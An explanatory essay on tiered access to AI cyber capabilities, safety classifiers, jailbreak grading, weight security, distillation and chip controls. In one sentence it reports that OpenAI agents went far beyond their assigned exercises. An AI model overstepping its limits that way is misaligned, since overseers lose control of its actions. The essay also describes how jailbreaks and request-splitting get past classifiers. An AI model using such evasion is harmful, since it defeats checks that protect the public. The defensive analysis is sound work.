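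On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and all had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

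Even 200 organisations were far too few, since Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It added that general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it put Fable 5 on general sale and called the safeguards robust enough. The two statements can be reconciled, because Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and those on Fable 5 at launch were strong but quite imprecise.

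In August, Anthropic began selling the results of Mythos 5 to people who could not use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model with their own instructions. Its product Claude Security runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Partners began building Mythos 5 into their own security products on the same principle. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of credits for work on open-source software.

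Selling the results of a scan instead of access to the model removes much of the danger, but a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. Someone could also copy another project's open-source code into their own repository and ask for a scan, so such a product needs some way to check who maintains the code.

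### The three tiers of October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with a programme that any security team could apply to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
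| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of experience, such as professional certificates, accreditation or a redacted test report | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
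| Security | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, background checks, controlled devices and limits on outgoing traffic | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived access keys. No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a bank's attack team still cannot get help with dangerous biology. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can check for misuse.

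Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A firm that serves clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only finished work, and defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or read its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own instructions.

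Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without having to reapply for current models. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, so some early partners probably now have more offensive capability than they could justify as new applicants.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI achieved something similar by training separate models. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as they stood in May. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, and the version for verified defenders writes it. When the user then asks to try the exploit on a live server, that version declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and breaks into a test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it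 to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

By November the scheme was called Daybreak and had two levels above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is open to organisations and individual adults, and covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red is open only to organisations and covers advanced security assessments. OpenAI sets the safeguards separately for each model. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests from Blue users, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for anyone without Red. Organisations with Red still need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

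Holding back the newest model gives OpenAI time to learn how people misuse it, but leaves many verified defenders with an older one. OpenAI is also stricter than Anthropic about resale. Daybreak members may not use their access to serve customers, and OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it, an easy precaution that keeps the extra functions from going to every employee of an approved company by default.

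### Safety classifiers and the safety margin

For people outside these programmes, everything depends on the classifiers. A classifier reads the request, and the answer as the model produces it, and estimates whether they belong to a forbidden category. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5 should block them all.
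- High-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking in, is routine for professionals. Fable 5 blocks it because the text of a request cannot prove that the user has permission.
- Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign work, such as debugging or repairing a known flaw, should go through. Blocks here are mostly mistakes.

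The blocked requests in the third and fourth groups make up the safety margin. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests by setting the classifiers to allow only those that look very clearly safe. The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a minor jailbreak may reach only the edge of the blocked area, where requests are probably harmless anyway. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model.

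The boundary between the second and third categories looks very hard to police. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that only Fable can find. Customers ask for both in the same words, so the classifier would have to estimate how hard a new flaw was to find and track what every rival model can do.

Before launch, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks no one can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

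### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier detects 99 per cent of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the others. It blocks 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also blocks 2 per cent of 999,000 harmless requests, which is 19,980. The share of blocks that are correct is

990 / (990 + 19,980) ≈ 4.7 per cent.

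Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a high detection rate can still be wrong 19 times out of 20 when it blocks someone. User complaints about absurd refusals are therefore not evidence that the classifier is bad.

A larger safety margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If it raised detection to 99.9 per cent and false alarms to 5 per cent, the classifier would miss 1 harmful request and block 49,950 harmless ones. It would catch nine more harmful requests than before and block 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if a missed request could help start a pandemic, but not if it would produce a crude phishing email. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model, which makes each false alarm less disruptive, so it can use a larger margin than a company that simply refuses them.

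The same calculation shows why verified users should have looser classifiers. If vetting leaves only 10 harmful requests in a million, the original classifier would block about 20,000 legitimate requests from the people the programme is meant to serve, and fewer than one in 2,000 of its blocks would be correct. But a harmful request from a vetted user may do more damage, so the developer still needs to keep logs and be able to withdraw access.

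The 10 missed requests may also understate the danger. If the classifier catches 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Closing accounts after repeated blocks helps, but a legitimate security researcher may trigger the classifier all day, so a developer can't safely automate closures based only on the number of blocks.

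### Grading a jailbreak

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with an order that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic trained a replacement classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not measure the share of all harmful requests that the classifier blocks. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging than the old one did.

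Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the report. Developers and officials had no agreed way to say how serious such a finding was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic drafted a scale with four criteria:

| Criterion | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up experts |
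| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. Assessors can raise the final level when the sum underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

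Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before that would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity therefore falls as rival models improve, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. That makes sense for deciding how urgently one company should act, but it could lead every company to treat its own jailbreak as minor because all the others have the same one.

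A developer also has an interest in a low score for its own product, so a scale would be more credible if somebody else did the scoring. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's new channel for Fable 5, which accepts reports from anyone, requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers warn other companies, but notes that the channel does not pay researchers and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

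### Three designs for tiered access

The cyber programmes follow a strategy called differential access, which tries to give defenders better tools than attackers can get. The developer first assesses what the model can do and decides what it wants to protect. It then ranks possible users by how much depends on them and how well they could use and guard a powerful tool. It promotes access to weak capabilities as widely as possible, manages access to stronger ones through identity checks and monitoring, and by default denies access to the most dangerous ones to all but a few users. The operator of a very strong system could keep it locked away and still help hospitals or power companies by staging trial attacks on them at their request and telling them what to fix.

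Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes classifying a model's answers as well as the people and organisations that use it. Experts would divide a subject into categories and decide what credential, if any, each requires. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would be open to all, instructions for editing genes would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produces it, and if the user lacked the necessary credential, it would refuse and state which one is needed.

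The proposal considers three ways to give customers the useful functions without the dangerous ones. Separate models for each kind of user would be the most secure option but expensive to maintain. External classifiers already exist, though a clever attacker may fool one that is weaker than the model it monitors. The third option is to store each sensitive subject in its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept the module from activating to avoid detection would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody has tested this yet.

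Wybitul estimates that only 0.85 per cent of queries would face a check even if the system stopped every question about pathogens. That burden seems small for the public, but it would fall almost entirely on biologists.

Both designs leave the developer in charge. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators or an independent standards body assign whole systems to tiers. The first tier, for learning, has limited abilities and open weights. The second, for research and development, adds registration and monitoring as capability rises. The third, for frontier systems, admits only vetted organisations and purposes. Assessors rate a system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating decides:

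T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A school tutor built on a frontier model would belong in the third tier, because its harmless purpose cannot lower its capability rating.

The rule stops a developer from hiding one alarming result in an average, but it is hard to apply to Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos. A regulator who rated the model alone would put both in the third tier and end Fable's general sale. Rating the model together with its classifiers might put Fable in a lower tier, but the regulator would then have to decide how much to trust the classifiers. The scheme needs to address this, because selling restricted versions of dangerous models is now normal practice.

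### Identity checks

All three designs assume that someone can identify the user. A passport check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it or what they intend. Attackers can steal an approved account, bribe an employee or set up a real company with real staff to qualify for access. People without authorisation have used Mythos Preview.

Companies now do more to verify who is using an account. OpenAI requires individual members of Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key that nobody can copy. But it had to remove some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked the owners to reapply. These checks are useful mainly because they make misuse traceable. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 a person, and expects it to deter people and leave evidence for investigators. Such a check won't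 do much against a foreign intelligence service, which has many identities to use.

Checks also create a new target for thieves, who could use a record linking named security teams to their requests to find systems with unrepaired flaws. Anthropic deletes retained data from its Mythos-class models after 30 days in almost all cases, and logs each time an employee views it. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the data on infrastructure they control.

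### Harmful work in harmless parts

A person who wants help with a forbidden project can break it into questions that each look ordinary. A classifier that judges one request at a time is unlikely to catch this. If the project needs 20 questions, and the classifier flags each one only at its false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. The attacker can also reword any question that is flagged.

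Wybitul's design is the best at separating useful functions from dangerous ones. It refuses sensitive questions by default, however innocent they look, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker who lacks a credential. It fails when ordinary work also needs every part of the harmful project, because then no category can separate out the dangerous part. This is probably true of writing software, since most of the code in an attack program is ordinary code.

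The alternative is to look at many requests together. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This works as long as the attacker uses one account on one service. If the attacker sends the difficult questions to Fable 5 and the obviously criminal ones to an open-weight model, no company sees all the requests. Differential access and the multi-tier model do little about this, apart from keeping the most capable systems away from unknown users.

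### Defenders without access

Restricting a tool harms defenders whenever attackers get similar tools elsewhere. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms compete, so a laboratory that gives one access and refuses another may decide which wins customers.

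The October programme has published criteria, which are an improvement on lobbying but still leave people out. Anthropic may refuse an organisation because of its country's laws, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, or its work for military, intelligence or police customers. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Wybitul sensibly suggests manual approval for researchers whose countries do not issue the right certificates, though this is slow.

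A small hospital may qualify for Defense Access but have no staff who can use it. Differential access treats hospitals like this as a separate group, because much depends on them and they are poorly equipped to guard or operate a powerful tool. Managed services suit them much better than direct access, since a specialist firm can run the model and deliver the repairs. Whether these services reach enough hospitals depends on who pays, and credits for open-source projects don't cover a hospital's own network.

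Refused applicants also need a way to challenge the decision. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days with stronger evidence, but it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI tells individuals who fail verification that its support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because impostors would learn how to pass from a full explanation. An outside reviewer who could see the reasons in confidence would protect honest applicants and would notice if a laboratory kept refusing firms that compete with its own security products.

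## Protecting the weights, limiting distillation and controlling chips

A rival that no developer would approve as a customer can still get a restricted capability by stealing the restricted model's weights, training another model on its answers, or building a comparable model independently.

| Route | What the rival needs | What it gets | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A break-in or a disloyal employee, and enough chips to run the model | The whole model, with safeguards it can remove | Security around the weights |
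| Distillation | Many accounts, and chips to train a model | An imperfect copy of what customers see | Finding and closing the accounts |
| Independent training | Thousands of advanced chips, data and skilled staff | A model of its own | Controls on chips |

A rival that trains its own model also gains from knowing the leader's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods can leak in a brief conversation.

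### RAND's security levels

Stealing a model's weights gives a rival the most for the least money. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods against other targets. The RAND report sets out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

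| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL2 mostly means doing ordinary corporate security thoroughly, such as encrypting the weights, keeping them on servers and guarding the data centre. SL3 adds protection against insiders and a second, independent layer of defence. SL4 isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. That is difficult for a company that sells access, because its model has to stay online to answer customers.

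The evidence for the upper levels is weaker than for the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about what ordinary criminals can do but disagreed much more about states, whose best operations usually stay secret. A developer that meets every SL4 measure has good reason to expect protection from most state attacks but can't be sure of it.

### What developers have claimed

When Anthropic replaced its original safety policy in 2026, it explained that the old policy had required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. The company had adopted these stricter safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy requires protection against insiders. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including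 the chief executive, and cites RAND's SL4. Mowshowitz objects that the policy does too little to make Anthropic follow its own recommendations for the industry.

Recommending a security level also does not show that any developer has reached it. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its processes, including those for security. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. The FAR.AI talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* noted that developers do not publicly state their level, and that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A laboratory that allowed this would fail SL2.

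SL5 is further off. Its first detailed specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, staff screening and facilities. The programme would protect AI systems from nearly all attackers and give the government the option of SL5 if that became strategically important. It would be unnecessary if companies could already buy SL5 security, so an outsider should assume that a determined major power could steal any model now in commercial use.

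### Insiders

Employees with access to the weights could steal them without breaking in. RAND's main remedy is to give fewer people access and have them work through a narrow software interface that lets them run or train the model but not copy it. The most sensitive actions need approval from several people. These limits burden researchers less than they might seem to, because most research requires using the weights but very little requires reading them directly.

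Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives matters because anyone who can order the security team to make an exception can defeat all of these measures. Developers should also apply the measures to their own AI agents. An agent that does research on a model may have the same access as the researcher it works for, and in July 2026 the OpenAI agents went far beyond their assigned exercises.

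### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a large model makes it hard to steal quietly. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10^12 bytes of 8 bits each. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can move them in

(2 × 10^12 × 8) / 10^10 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. If the machines can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would be obsolete, and the security team would have had all that time to notice.

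A thief could cut this to 500 days by storing each number in the model with a quarter as many bits, which often leaves the model usable. Using ten exits that each allowed a gigabyte a day would cut it further, to 50 days. The limit therefore has to cover all the exits together, and hardware should enforce it, because an intruder who controls the software could lift a software limit. The limit doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so SL4 bans other devices near the machines.

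A daily limit on outgoing data is harder to keep low when a service has paying customers. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text, so a gigabyte a day allows only about 250,000 such answers. If a service sent out 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use the whole allowance could take the weights in 20 days. It would help to send answers through a separate channel that checks whether they are really text. If a thief could then disguise weights as only 1 per cent of that traffic, the theft would again take 2,000 days. Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025.

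### The cost to research speed

Strict security slows research because staff have to wait for approvals, can't move a model to a convenient machine and can't freely install outside software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for "productivity-optimised" standards for this reason. Good measurements of the delay are lacking, but a rough calculation shows how a company might weigh it.

Suppose strict security slows a company's research by 10 per cent, so that a year's work takes 13.3 months, and that a theft would wipe out its seven-month lead. Considering only its competitive position, the company should accept the 1.3-month delay if the security lowers the chance of theft by more than 1.3/7, or about 19 percentage points. A company that puts the chance of theft at 10 per cent would refuse. But a stolen model could also harm everyone else, and the company would bear little of that harm,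 so it will tend to choose weaker security than the public would want. This is the best argument for requiring a security level by law or paying for it with public money.

### How answers become training data

Even perfect security around the weights would not prevent distillation, because the copied abilities leave in answers that the developer sells. The rival sends the model a great many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model, called the student, to produce them. If x is a prompt and y_1, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

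L = −Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and q is the probability that the student gives to each one after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. L is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. The rival needs only the text for this.

Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. A rival can also use the stronger model to grade the student's work or create practice tasks for it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the technique itself is legitimate.

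### Large-scale copying in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges with the model, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a list of criteria. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

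Copying on this scale is cheap. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens. They would cost $1.6 million at $50 per million tokens, the price Anthropic later set for Fable 5. The text would take up only about 130 gigabytes, much less than the weights.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to American lawmakers the same month. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3. The science adviser Michael Kratsios said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and said distillation was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press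 Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

The evidence for the February campaigns is fairly specific. Anthropic matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign to MiniMax's published product plans. But Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The claim about Kimi K3 needs particular care because copying from Fable 5 could probably explain only the last stage of K3's training. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Fable first went on sale, and Fable was off the market for part of that time.

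### What detection can do

The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is normal for a programmer. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and timing. Anthropic therefore looks for coordinated groups of accounts and shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud providers.

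Resellers make distillation harder to stop. They run large networks of fraudulent accounts and mix the copying with ordinary customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Detecting these accounts sooner can still hinder a rival by forcing it to open more of them. If a rival needs 16 million exchanges and the developer closes each account after 670, the rival needs about 24,000 accounts. If the developer closes each account after 67, the rival needs about 240,000, each with its own identity and payment details.

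Some evidence suggests that these defences now work. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and had not done so by the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

No defence can stop the leak entirely, because an answer worth paying for can usually also be used to train another model. A developer could hide the model's reasoning or make its answers less informative, but that would also make the model less useful to honest customers. The developer has more control over which abilities leak. Fable's classifiers block most requests for exploits, so a rival can't collect many exploits from it directly. But skill at writing exploits comes with skill at coding, which is what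 the copiers wanted. A model that learns to code from Fable's answers may therefore also gain some ability to write exploits, without the classifiers that block requests for them.

It is uncertain how much of the original model's capability a student model gains through distillation. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in an April memorandum that foreign copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. That is plausible, since the student learns from only a sample of what the original can do.

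Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a US bill, which a House committee advanced in April, that would publicly list companies responsible for copying models through distillation and authorise sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that policy should also address these companies' access to advanced chips, since collecting a model's answers is of little use to a company that can't train its own model on them.

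### Why large training runs need scarce hardware

A rival that can neither steal nor copy a model has to train its own, which takes many chips running at the same time. RAND estimated that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took thousands of chip-years. A run that needed 3,000 chip-years would take about five weeks on 30,000 chips. On 750 chips it would take four years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. The chips must also exchange results constantly over fast links, so ordinary computers scattered around the world are a poor substitute.

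Governments can control these chips because only a few factories can make them, and those factories depend on specialised equipment. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November to close that gap. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power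 to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer chips of a newer model. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected data centres, which would be enough for many experiments but not for one very large training run.

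The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule adds no new protection for model weights, and it removes the separate export category for them, which came from a Biden-era rule that the government had stopped enforcing.

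A week later, The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, instead of its usual six months, if it lost all its overseas computing. The report cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the restrictions could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts came from unnamed people while existing data centres could still apply for licences. The next two or three release dates will be better evidence.

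### Efficiency, smuggling and Chinese chips

Better methods can reduce the number of chips a company needs. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Anthropic argues that China's rapid progress in general does not show that export controls have failed, because much of it depended on copying American models. If the new safeguards against distillation hold, the coming year will test whether Chinese companies can progress as quickly without copying.

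Chip controls are better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular capability out of reach, because AI methods can become more efficient. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for any given capability. A company with 1,000 chips can now do what used to take 2,000. A leader with 10,000 chips keeps its tenfold advantage if it learns the method too. But if a dangerous capability used to take 2,000 chips, the smaller company can now reach it.

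Smuggling and weak enforcement reduce the effect further. Besides using the smuggling network that Gomes describes, companies may have obtained chips through routes that looked legal. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Chinese companies might have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. Park (2026) reports in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot used advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. American policy has also been inconsistent. Baker McKenzie notes that in January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge them case by case.

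China can also make its own chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Huawei as increasingly central now that the US government and American AI labs are trying to block chip smuggling, chip rental and the copying of model answers all at once. Each new restriction gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei, and the extra sales help it improve. The controls could therefore delay Chinese developers now but weaken American leverage later. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many competitive chips Huawei can produce, and how soon.

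### Further measures and their readiness

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates many other measures by technical readiness. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
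| Structured access | Let selected users reach a model without giving them the weights | High |
| Tracking of chip shipments | Record where manufacturers and distributors send chips | High |
| Security for weights | Prevent theft and leaks | Medium |
| Inference-only chips | Run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Location tracking in hardware | Let a chip confirm remotely where it is | Low |
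| Models tied to particular hardware | Make stolen weights hard to run elsewhere | Low |
| Models that resist retraining | Stop a holder from adding dangerous abilities | Low |

The ratings are preliminary and more than a year old. They also concern only the technology, so a measure rated "high" may still be politically difficult. Location tracking would help most against smuggling, and would also make a treaty on chip use easier to verify.

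Tying a model to particular hardware would make stealing it much less useful, because the thief would need the right chips as well as the weights. It would not prevent distillation, because a distilled model is a new model that its owner can run on any hardware.

A model that resisted retraining would be valuable even after its weights were stolen or deliberately released. But a thief with the weights can privately try any number of retraining methods and needs only one to work. The resistance would also have to cover abilities that the model already has but refuses to use, such as Mythos Preview's skill at exploits. Until someone demonstrates a model that resists retraining under those conditions, a developer should assume that anyone who gets the weights can use all of the model's abilities.

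## How long secrets last among many people

Strict limits on outgoing data can keep a model's weights inside a building for years, but anyone who works with the model can leave knowing facts about it. Some are harmless, while others would show a rival what to build or a stranger how to log in. How long a fact stays secret depends on how many people know it, how likely each of them is to let it slip, and whether an outsider could work it out alone.

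### Four kinds of secret

A holder may want to hide that a system exists, what it can do, how to reach it, or how to make it.

| Secret | Who usually knows it | How it gets out | Can the holder undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Everyone involved, including suppliers and officials | Gossip, or a file left in the wrong place | No, but the damage may be minor |
| What it can do | Testers, customers and officials | A test result, or a story about something it did | No, and rivals now know what to aim for |
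| How to reach it | Customers' staff and contractors | A shared or stolen login | Partly, by closing the account |
| How to make it | The researchers, and anyone who can open their files | A conversation, a copied document or a change of job | No, though a rival still needs chips and skilled staff |

Perhaps fifty researchers understand how a company trained its best model, while thousands of operators, customers, contractors and officials know that the model exists and roughly what it does. A bank analyst who uses it to check code can't reveal how it was trained, but she can tell a friend about it, describe a flaw it found or lend someone her login. She can also expose her login without noticing.

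Non-experts occasionally give away a method, because a person can copy a document without understanding it. An administrator who looks after the researchers' files, for example, may know little about training. A holder estimating how many people could reveal its methods should therefore count everyone who can open the files as well as everyone who could explain the methods.

### The leak formula

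Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has a small chance p of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The expected number of leaks in t years is Npt, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−Npt).

The term exp(−Npt) is the chance that nobody leaks. For one year the formula gives:

| People who know | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% |
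| 300 | 3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% |

Because N and t multiply, 300 people keeping a secret for ten years run the same risk as 3,000 people keeping it for one. N also includes people who have left. If a fifth of a 300-person team leaves each year and the company replaces them, 600 people know the secret after five years, half of them former employees.

The formula gives different answers for different secrets about the same model. Suppose that 50 researchers know the method and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it. Another 3,000 people know only that the model exists, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing that. The chance that the method leaks in a given year is 4.9 per cent, or about one leak every 20 years. The chance that the model's existence leaks is 26 per cent, or about one leak every three years. If six outside evaluators also learned the method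 and were as likely to leak it as the researchers, the yearly chance of the method leaking would rise only to 5.4 per cent, so the risk of leaks is a weak reason to exclude evaluators.

People do not leak independently. A dispute over safety may lead a whole team to talk to the press at once, and one careless supplier may expose everyone's logins. The formula is most useful for comparing arrangements, such as 300 people against 3,000, because those comparisons need only a rough value of p.

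### Grimes's estimate

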